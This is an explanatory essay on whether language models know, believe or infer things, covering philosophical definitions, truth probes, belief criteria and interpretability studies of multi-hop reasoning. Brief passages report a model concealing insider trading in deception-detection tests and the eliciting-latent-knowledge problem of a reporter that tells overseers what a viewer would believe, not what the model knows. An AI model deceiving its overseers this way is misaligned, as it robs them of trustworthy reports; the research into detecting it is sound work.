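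### Five definitions and a platypus

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues counted a language model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Many later studies did the same. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model can pass this test with one wording and fail with another. It might answer "Berlin" here but "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and worked out what each would require of a language model:

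- Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is true belief, but that nobody can hold a belief in isolation. The model must therefore be confident of P and of everything that follows from P, and it must not believe anything that implies that P is false.
- On the traditional definition, knowledge is justified true belief. The model must be confident of P and have a justification for it, such as sound reasoning or a training text that states P.
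- Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, so that nothing simpler can define it. Fierro and colleagues turn this into the requirement that P be in the model's "knowledge bank".
- Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from intellectual virtue. The model must arrive at P because it aims at the truth, and not by accident.
- J. L. Austin connects knowledge with being able to make correct and relevant assertions. The model must probably be right about P and about the relevant things that follow from it.

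They tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers included the claims that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two claims imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict version of true belief, the model does not know that they are. But it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, so it has justified true belief. It also meets the definition based on correct predictions, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

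The first verdict seems too harsh. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a statement about mammals in general, like "dogs have four legs", which a three-legged dog does not refute. On that reading, the model did not contradict itself. The requirement to believe everything that follows from P would also rule out human knowledge. To know the rules of chess, a person would need a correct belief, for every position, about whether White can force a win.

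The verdict on justification may be too generous. Chalmers notes that the reasoning a model writes out often gives a false account of why it gave its answer. A justified true belief can also be true by luck, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. In one well-known case, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. Similarly, a language model might guess from his name alone that Pierre Dubois speaks French. Fierro and colleagues mention a study that dealt with such guesses by discarding facts the model could predict without the essential part of the question.

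They also asked about 100 people, roughly half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic ("knowledge bank") | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
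| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

When asked whether language models know anything now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. In both groups, more people thought that such models could know things in principle than that they do now. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the groups disagreed because they defined knowledge slightly differently. That can be only part of the explanation, because both groups liked the definition in terms of virtue and disliked the "knowledge bank". The groups may also have disagreed about what language models do, which the computer scientists said they understood better.

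### Whether knowledge needs a definition

John Cook Wilson, who taught logic at Oxford until his death in 1915, would have rejected the whole list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Cook Wilson* reports his view that nobody can define knowledge in terms of belief. *Cook Wilson on knowledge and forms of thinking* (Longworth and Wimmer, 2022) discusses a letter in which he traced most fallacies about knowledge to "trying to explain the nature of knowing or apprehending".

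*John Cook Wilson on the indefinability of knowledge* sets out one of his arguments, which connects knowledge with the power to inquire. An inquiry makes sense only for someone who can come to know things, so anyone who asks what knowing is already relies on the ability she is asking about. This suggests that she can't build up an idea of knowing from parts that don't already involve it. She may still be able to learn about that ability, just as people use their eyes to study vision.

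Cook Wilson also held that knowledge excludes belief. It would be odd for a woman looking at the rain to say that she believes it is raining. If he was right, every definition of knowledge that begins with "true belief" is wrong. But a simpler explanation may be that her statement is true but misleading, because the weaker word "believes" suggests that she doesn't know. It would be just as odd for her to say that she likes her children, and nobody would conclude that people don't like those they love.

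In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson revived the idea that knowledge is basic. He compares knowing with being red. Everything red is coloured, but we can't define "red" as "coloured and something else" unless the something else is redness. Similarly, everything a person knows is true, but this doesn't mean that knowledge is truth plus something else. He explains belief in terms of knowledge, so that to believe P is, roughly, to treat P as if one knew it.

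The "knowledge bank" is a poor version of this view. Williamson insists that only truths can be known, but Fierro and colleagues say that the "knowledge bank", taken to the extreme, would mean that a model knows whatever it writes, including falsehoods. The philosophers who rejected the "knowledge bank" were therefore not necessarily rejecting Williamson's position.

If knowledge is indefinable, a psychologist can say that a child knows where her shoes are without defining "know", because competent speakers agree about such cases. They don't agree about language models, as the survey shows, so being free to skip the definition helps less there. But an indefinable word can still be connected to other words. For example, someone who knows where the shoes are can usually say so when asked in different ways, fetch them, and work out that they are not in the other room. Researchers can look for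 similar connections in a model and report which they find, without claiming that any set of them amounts to knowledge.

### "Cognizing" and tacit knowledge

Noam Chomsky faced the same demand for a definition when he said that children have innate knowledge of universal grammar, the core that he thinks all human languages share. Philosophers doubted that this was knowledge, since children can't state the rules or give reasons for them. According to a review of his *Rules and Representations* in The New York Review of Books, he replied with some irritation that they could say children "cognize" grammar instead.

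Linguists can study the rules of a language without deciding whether speakers know them. For example, English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to meet?" to "Who do you wanna meet?", but "Who do you wanna meet Bill?" sounds wrong. Chomsky's explanation was that "who" leaves a silent trace behind when it moves to the front of the question. In the question about Bill, the trace stands between "want" and "to" and prevents them from merging. Linguists can test that explanation on other sentences.

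Chomsky's main point was that cognizing is a physical state, not merely an ability. He argued that a person can lose the ability to speak after an injury and recover it later without learning the language again, so something must have remained in the meantime. Replacing the word "know" did not affect this claim. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, Chomsky complains that unclear ideas about "language" and "knowledge" have led to "pointless controversy".

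The new word, "cognize", removed an objection but added no evidence. The reviewer distinguishes a picture of what the world might be like from a hypothesis with observable consequences. He found only one place in Chomsky's book and a companion volume where universal grammar served as such a hypothesis. Chomsky had proposed a rule about two kinds of clause, found that it did not hold in Japanese, and concluded that the rule must be wrong. Likewise, researchers who wrote that a model "cognizes" a fact would avoid arguments about justification, but they would still have to show that the fact is somewhere in the model.

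Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers a weaker sense of "knows" that comes with a test. It uses the concept of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies described in 1990. Suppose a network completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". For Davies, it has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is if it meets three conditions:

- Its inputs and outputs have meanings.
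- A single internal mechanism produces the answer for all the sentences that depend on this fact.
- Those sentences have some property in common that causes the network to process them with this mechanism.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers, but researchers could detect the difference by altering parts of the network. If 20 sentences about the tower depend on one mechanism, altering it should change all 20 answers, whereas altering what a network had memorised for one sentence should leave the other 19 answers unchanged.

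Davies thought that networks of this kind could not meet the last condition, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The activations for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differ from those in "drinking coffee". Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to produce similar activations. But two similar activations can lie on opposite sides of a boundary where the network switches mechanisms, so most of the evidence has to come from the interventions.

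Budding's main example is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers to related questions also changed. For instance, it told people who wanted to see the tower to travel to Rome. This suggests that the model uses a shared mechanism for many sentences about the tower. But Chalmers reports that the change does not seem to work in reverse, since the altered model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". By Davies's standard, the model may have tacit knowledge of a rule that leads from the tower to a city, but not of a fact that it can use whether it starts from the tower or from the city.

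Budding doesn't claim that tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense, such as justified true belief. If a model has tacit knowledge of a fact, we can expect certain interventions to change many of its answers at once, but we can't conclude that the model has reasons for its answers.

### Reading truth from activations

Most experiments on what models know have tested only whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded language models' activations for each. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five subjects to classify statements as true or false, then tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was between 71 and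 83 per cent, depending on the language model.

The title claims more than this. The researchers wrote the statements and gave them to the model as input, so the model was not lying. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also noticed that the data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), reports that when they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This happened even when they trained the probe on some other negated sentences.

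Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid relying on labelled statements. In a 2022 paper they turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. They then trained a probe without telling it which was true. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements, training minimises:

(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first part of the loss is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small if the probe gives one of the statements a probability near 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 both times has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model.

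But many properties other than truth satisfy this formula. If most people believe one of the two statements and reject the other, a probe for popular belief satisfies it as well as a probe for truth. So does a probe that reverses every answer, giving the true statement 0.1 and the false one 0.9. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed with negated sentences. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that it could find a character's opinion instead. When they added the opinion of someone called Alice to a film review, the probe could pick out her opinion rather than whether the review was favourable.

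Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded in 2023 with cleaner data. They wrote unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers, and negated some of them. To check that a probe was not just detecting how probable the text was, they added texts that were neither true nor false but ended in a likely or unlikely word. They computed a truth direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, then moved activations along it while the model classified a statement as true or false. These interventions could make the model classify true statements as false and false ones as true, an effect that earlier results about accuracy could not have shown.

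Marks and Tegmark's results did not resolve the difficulty with negation. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the direction for statements like "The city of Lima is in Peru" seemed to differ from the direction for statements like "The city of Lima is not in Peru". One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that the model represents truth separately for different types of statement.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a simpler explanation, that models have one direction for truth in general and another that reverses for negated sentences. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The score along the general direction is then *t*, and the score along the other is *t* × *n*. In affirmative statements these are always equal, so a probe trained only on such statements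 can't tell them apart and may add them:

- Affirmative statements: *t* + *t* = 2*t*
- Negated statements: *t* − *t* = 0

The probe would classify every affirmative statement correctly but do no better than chance on negated ones. A probe that used only *t* × *n* would get every negated statement wrong. Real activations are less tidy, but this shows how Azaria and Mitchell's probe could fail even if the model handles negation well. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on both kinds of statement and reported an accuracy of about 94 per cent.

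### Truth and lie probes in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 few researchers doubted that a probe could separate simple true statements from false ones in many large models. In work on truth directions published that year, Ravfogel and colleagues asked why a model trained to predict text would develop such a separation. They trained a very small network on texts in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true ones, and false statements alongside other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. Shanahan and others have argued that a language model does not know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training goal does not determine how the system achieves it. The small network is an example of a system that predicts text better by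 distinguishing true statements from false ones.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, questioned whether "true" and "false" are enough categories for a probe. A probe with only these two must label "the hero of an unwritten novel lives in Lima" as one or the other, though it is neither. The study trained probes with a third category for such statements and found that models carry a separate signal for it. A low score on an ordinary truth probe may therefore mean that a model treats a statement as false or as neither true nor false.

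Lie detection is harder, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples in which Llama-3.3-70B was told to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still thought it insufficient as a robust defence.

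Such a probe would be less useful where deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. If the probe flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, fewer than one in eleven of the 1,094 flagged responses will be deceptive.

*Liars' Bench*, a collection of tens of thousands of lies and honest answers published in late 2025, tested detectors on a wider range of lies. Existing methods often failed when the conversation alone didn't reveal the lie, which is when someone would most want to look inside the model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* found in 2026 that being able to read truth from a model doesn't guarantee control over its answer. The probes of 2026 are good evidence that models carry information about truth, but whether a given probe reads what a model believes depends on what "believes" means.

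### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for answering that question. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe do not work on it. Economists, for example, can pay a forecaster according to her accuracy. Suppose she thinks the probability of rain is 0.7 and will receive one dollar minus the square of her error. She can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars if she reports 0.7, but only 0.70 dollars if she claims to be certain of rain, so she has a financial reason to report what she believes. Nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money anyway, but researchers can read and change its activations.

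They suggest that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: it marks statements correctly where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives the same verdict on different wordings, and also works for combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
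- Use: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

The last criterion resembles Harding's requirement that a network use a representation, but it is harder to test because a belief can affect almost anything, whereas a state that represents grammatical number should affect the choice between "is" and "are". Someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry will take one out in the rain, recommend one to a friend and perhaps buy shares in an umbrella company.

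Suppose the team whose truth direction sorted 95 per cent of statements correctly applies these criteria. It first tests the direction on 1,000 new statements and their negations. If the direction were equally accurate for both and its errors were independent, a statement and its negation would fall on opposite sides of the cut-off in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of pairs, but only 62 per cent of pairs do. The direction sorts 91 per cent of statements about chemistry correctly, but only 58 per cent of statements about arithmetic.

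Steering along the direction reverses the model's answer to "True or false?" in 80 per cent of cases. The team then shifts the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model still recommends the umbrella. If this happens with many such questions, the direction affects whether the model labels statements true or false, but not how it uses them to answer other questions.

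The direction does well on accuracy, badly on coherence and moderately on uniformity, and the evidence that the model uses it covers only one task. The team should not write that it has found the model's beliefs, but it could write that the direction tracks the truth of affirmative statements about some subjects and influences the model's true-or-false answers. It should also train a new probe on both affirmative and negated statements, because the poor coherence may be due to the probe rather than the model.

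The criteria are open to question. Requiring accuracy seems to rule out beliefs in a model trained entirely on falsehoods, although a person brought up on falsehoods would still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but decided that this would usually be too hard to test. They allow that it may be the better criterion for models trained on specially chosen texts. A practical reason not to rely on accuracy alone is that we can measure it only where we already know the answers, whereas we want to read a model's beliefs mainly where we don't.

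Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity reflects researchers' needs more than the nature of belief. A model might keep track of truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers. A lie detector would then have no single state to read, but this is hardly a reason to say that the model believes nothing about either subject.

A state that met all four criteria would justify the word "believes". "Knows" also requires the belief to be true and, on most accounts, to have been formed in the right way, and a probe does not show how a belief was formed. Before saying "the model knows that P", a team could establish the belief and then check whether the model would have answered differently if the facts it learned from had been different.

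### A log of everything a system thinks

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which means recording all of an AI system's important attitudes over time, not only its beliefs. The log of a chess program might show that the program has the goal of winning, judges with a probability of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move. A better log would also show which attitudes were the reasons for others and which mechanisms produced them.

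No log of a system's attitudes could be complete. A system that believes Lima is in Peru arguably also believes that either Lima is in Peru or Paris is in Spain, and so on for endlessly many other statements. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or the attitudes that matter most, though which ones matter depends on who will read the log.

Current methods each supply part of what he wants. An ordinary probe can test for a proposition, but researchers have to choose the proposition beforehand and know when it is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced this problem in 2024 by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries, and another that finds which name goes with which country. When a model was given a story, they could read from its activations that Greg lives in Italy. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which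 are active at once. They do not require researchers to choose concepts in advance, but a list of active concepts does not determine which proposition the system represents or what attitude it has to that proposition.

The proposal also leaves open what it takes for a system to have an attitude. Chalmers calls a theory of this "psychosemantics". He doesn't claim to have a complete one, but he says it will probably refer to both the information a state carries and how the system uses it. Suppose the chess program logs its confidence as 0.8, a probe gives 0.6, and the program sacrifices pieces as if it were almost certain. A researcher can record all three without defining belief, but she needs a definition to decide which one is the program's degree of belief.

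Beliefs and goals also depend on each other. Chalmers says that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. If a chatbot tells a user that bats are blind, it may believe this and aim to inform her, or it may believe that bats can see and aim to agree with her. To distinguish these cases, a log must include evidence about either the belief or the goal that does not assume the other.

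Chalmers avoids disputes about whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. A thermostat can then represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. This is a reasonable choice for research, but it changes what a reader may conclude from a log. Someone who reads that a system has the goal of winning may expect it to look for new ways to win when the usual ones fail, and a thermostat does nothing comparable. Whoever writes the log would have to state whether "goal" supports that expectation.

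### Asking a model for what it "knows"

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. A thief could steal the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor might "know" that someone had tampered with the camera, even though the images it forecasts look fine. The quotation marks around "know" are in the report, which is about how to train the system to tell us what it knows.

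The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part that answers questions from the predictor's internal states, and train it on cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. One translates the predictor's states into answers, and the other works out what a person watching the camera would say. Their answers differ only when someone has fooled the camera, and people can't supply the right answers for training in those cases.

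The report does not define "knows". It works like a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a possible situation where that method would produce the wrong reporter. In the diamond example, the predictor might forecast the images by calculating the thief's movements step by step, including how he places the picture. A reporter that then says the diamond is safe has failed, whatever knowledge is exactly. Christiano and colleagues can therefore reject a method by finding one clear failure, much as Crick and Koch could compare clear cases of consciousness without defining it.

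Clear failures are less helpful for showing that a method has succeeded. Anyone who claims that a reporter passes on everything the predictor knows has to say what the predictor knows. The philosopher Derek Shiller raised the related objection that the project needs a way to distinguish beliefs from other representations. For example, the predictor might represent the diamond as safe because it is modelling what a guard will think when he looks at the screen. A reporter that read out this state would accurately translate a representation that the predictor doesn't treat as true.

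Alex Flint had tried to provide the missing analysis in a series of essays earlier in 2021. He wanted to be able to tell when a system was accumulating knowledge, including knowledge its developers did not expect, by examining it as a physical object. He considered four accounts and rejected each of them:

- Knowledge is resemblance between a map and its territory. But a computer can store a map of a coast in a file that looks nothing like the coast.
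- Knowledge is mutual information, the statistical dependence between an object and its surroundings. But a rock carries a great deal of information about what has happened to it, and nobody would say that it knows any of this.
- Knowledge is information in the digital states of a computer, as opposed to its atoms. But a recorder that merely stores video has at least as much of this as a computer that has worked out what the video shows.
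- Knowledge is whatever enables a system to act effectively. But if sailors map a coast and their ship sinks before anyone can use the map, they had still gained knowledge.

Flint ended the series without a definition. The failures are instructive because three of the accounts closely match the information, format and use that researchers look for when they say a network represents something. Each of these can be good evidence of knowledge in a particular case without being what knowledge is. Flint's counterexamples count against the accounts as general definitions, but a team can still stipulate that, in its paper, a predictor "knows" about tampering if a probe can detect the tampering from the predictor's internal state and changing that state alters the forecasts.

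The Alignment Research Center later tried to do without the word "knows". In 2022 Christiano proposed looking for cases in which a model gives its usual output for an unusual reason, which he called mechanistic anomaly detection. In training, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If the forecast images later show a diamond because of a picture in front of the camera, an alarm should go off, whether or not the predictor "knows" what has happened. This replaces the problem of defining knowledge with the problem of defining when two outputs have the same reason. The owner of the diamond also learns less, because the alarm would go off whether a thief had stolen it or someone had only replaced the camera.

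## Saying that a network infers something

A person who knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas can work out the capital of the state containing Dallas without ever having been told it. Language models also answer such questions, and researchers often say that the models infer the answer. "Infer" has at least four senses in this research, and evidence that a model infers in one sense may not show that it infers in another.

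| Sense | A system infers something if | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | someone runs it after training | Any output |
| Bayesian | its forecasts change with new evidence as Bayes' rule requires | A comparison with the forecasts of a Bayesian predictor |
| Causal | its answer depends on an internal state that stands for an intermediate conclusion | A change in the answer when researchers replace that state |
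| Thinker's | it draws a conclusion because it takes its premises to support it | In dispute |

In the engineering sense, a model that prints "7" in response to every input performs inference each time. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses this sense when it describes a model's predictions "at inference time", and the Bayesian sense when it concludes that the model "performs Bayesian inference in context". Few readers will confuse these two senses, but the causal sense and the thinker's sense are easier to mix up, because "the model inferred that Dallas is in Texas and concluded that the answer was Austin" could express either.

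### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) introduces the thinker's sense with an example. Someone wakes up and recalls that it rained in the night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Drawing this conclusion takes little effort, but it is still something he does. Boghossian sets aside the automatic processing by which people see that one object is farther away than another, so Helmholtz's unconscious inferences would not count as inference in this sense.

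One belief can also cause another without any inference. Suppose recalling the rain makes a woman anxious, and her anxiety leads her to believe she will lose her job. Her belief about the rain caused her belief about the job, but she did not infer one from the other. Boghossian's "taking condition" excludes such cases. It requires a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. She can be wrong about the support, so the condition allows for bad inferences.

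In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue that shows why this condition is hard to meet. Achilles wants a tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, on the basis of two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. The tortoise keeps accepting premises but never draws the conclusion.

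The same thing threatens to happen to anyone who meets the taking condition:

1. To infer Z from A and B, a thinker must take A and B to support Z.
2. Suppose that this taking is a further belief, C.
3. If C can help her to reach Z only as another premise, she is now inferring Z from A, B and C.
4. She must then take A, B and C to support Z, which requires another belief, and so on.

A defender of the taking condition might deny the second step and say that taking is following a rule, such as "from P and 'if P then Q', conclude Q". But a rule is general, so the thinker seems to need an inference to apply it to a particular case. Her brain could apply the rule automatically, but Boghossian thinks this would not explain reasoning as something that a person does. Wright (2012) agrees that an automatic process would not explain this if the taking condition holds, and concludes that we should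 drop the condition.

Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the taking condition. He argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think people get by inference, though he doesn't claim that it is incoherent. A three-year-old who finds that her toy isn't in the box and then looks under the bed seems to have inferred something, although she may never have thought about one claim supporting another.

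*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test for theories of inference. A good theory should explain why nobody can sensibly draw a conclusion and reject the inference at the same time, as in "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The paper starts from a similar absurdity, Moore's paradox, in which someone says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true.

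Another way to avoid the regress is to treat taking as a disposition. On this view, a person takes P and "if P then Q" to support Q if her mind is organised so that she moves from any pair of thoughts of this form to the corresponding conclusion. She needs no further belief that the premises support the conclusion. This is the account a network could most easily satisfy, because researchers can test for such a disposition.

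*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) again defends the view that inference is something a thinker does, and also distinguishes inference from argument. A model that prints "Dallas is in Texas, so the answer is Austin" has produced an argument, but that does not establish that it inferred anything.

### From Dallas to Austin

The causal sense of "infer" doesn't require a thinker or a belief about support. But a correct answer isn't enough to show that a model inferred something in this sense. It may output "Austin" just because "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together in its training texts.

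Researchers can choose questions that make this explanation less likely. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use questions such as "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model might have seen her name near "United States", or might guess it because it is a common answer. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

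*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trains models on invented facts, which they cannot have seen before. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A model may therefore have learned both facts it needs and still be unable to combine them.

Even success with new combinations doesn't prove that a model went through the intermediate step. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), models learned that *a* leads to *b* and that *b* leads to *c*, but could not get from *a* to *c*. They succeeded after training that also taught them to map each *b* to itself. Yet the paper describes a solution that needs only one layer, which it calls a shortcut rather than step-by-step reasoning. Researchers have to examine and change a model's internal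 states to find out how it reached its answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a more interpretable substitute for the model out of transcoder features and traced which features influenced which others. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

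A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they altered the original to test it:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. In a similar demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public website for such experiments, interrupting the "capital" step makes a model answer "Texas".
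- Replacing the Texas features with features for California, taken from the same question about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The replacement gave the most informative of these results. The model gave the answer that would be right if Dallas were in California, which we would expect if a later step uses whichever U.S. state the earlier step supplies. If the replacement had only damaged the model's internal state, the model might have given any wrong answer.

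But this is one question, and Lindsey and colleagues chose it because their method worked on it. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their examples to show that such mechanisms exist, not how common they are.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026, tested replacement on a larger set of questions and on newer Claude models. For each word, its method finds a direction in the model's activations that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping that direction for the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected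 new answer the model's first choice 54 per cent of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might have contained some of the direction for "6", in which case the exchange would have inserted the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared exchanging the intermediate concepts with exchanging the answers. If both worked the same way, they should take effect at the same depth in the network. Exchanging the concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the number of legs.

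Another experiment used passages in Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active whether the model was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, or continuing the passage. Replacing it with the direction for "French" changed the language the model named and the author, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. As with probes, finding a concept in the activations does not show that the model uses it for a given task.

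The 30 per cent of exchanges that failed on Sonnet and Opus are harder to interpret, because a model can use the intermediate step and a shortcut together. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes the answer as a mixture of the two. For the question about Dallas, this gives:

P(Austin) ≈ P(steps) × P(Texas | Dallas) × P(Austin | Texas) + P(direct) × P(Austin | direct)

Suppose that the weights of the two routes are 0.3 for the steps and 0.7 for direct recall, and that the other probabilities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, in the order of the formula. The steps then contribute about 0.26 to "Austin" and direct recall contributes 0.56. If researchers replace Texas with California and this affects only the steps, "Sacramento" gets 0.26 and "Austin" keeps 0.56. The model still answers "Austin", even though the steps through Texas contributed to its original answer. If the weights were swapped, "Sacramento"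 would be the first choice, with 0.60 against 0.24, even though direct recall still contributed to "Austin". Reporting how far the probabilities moved is therefore more informative than counting how often the first choice changed.

How a model reaches an answer matters to anyone who edits it, as it did with the sentences about the Eiffel Tower. If Texas moved its capital, a single edit could correct the answers about Dallas, El Paso and Lubbock only if the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in all three.

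### Bayesian inference from context

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained this as implicit Bayesian inference about the hidden source of the examples. Their claim is about how the model's predictions change, and it doesn't require the model to reach an intermediate conclusion like "Texas".

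Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand, and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails. By Bayes' rule:

- Probability of these tosses if the coin is the 0.8 one: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128
- Probability if it is the 0.2 one: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032
- Probability that it is the 0.8 one: 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8
- Probability that the next toss is heads: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

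If every bias between 0 and 1 had been equally likely beforehand, the forecast would be 0.6. Someone who says a network is Bayesian therefore has to say which prior it starts from.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on coins like these and another on coins with any bias. On the two-valued coins, the first transformer's total loss over 256 forecasts was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits. The close match is impressive but not surprising, because the Bayesian predictor minimises the loss used in training.

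Feder and Urbanke therefore also tested networks on sequences unlike those in training. In one case, each symbol stood for a pair of parts that changed independently, and the network had learned which symbol stood for which pair. They then scrambled the symbols. They calculated that a Bayesian predictor that kept its old assumptions would indefinitely lose 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source. By the same measure, the network lost 2.309 bits per symbol.

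The network failed by almost exactly the predicted amount. But a predictor that kept separate counts for the two parts, without assigning probabilities to any hypotheses, would approach the same loss. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that agreement in loss "does not establish posterior computation", meaning computation of the hypotheses' probabilities given the evidence. Their networks were also small, with at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols.

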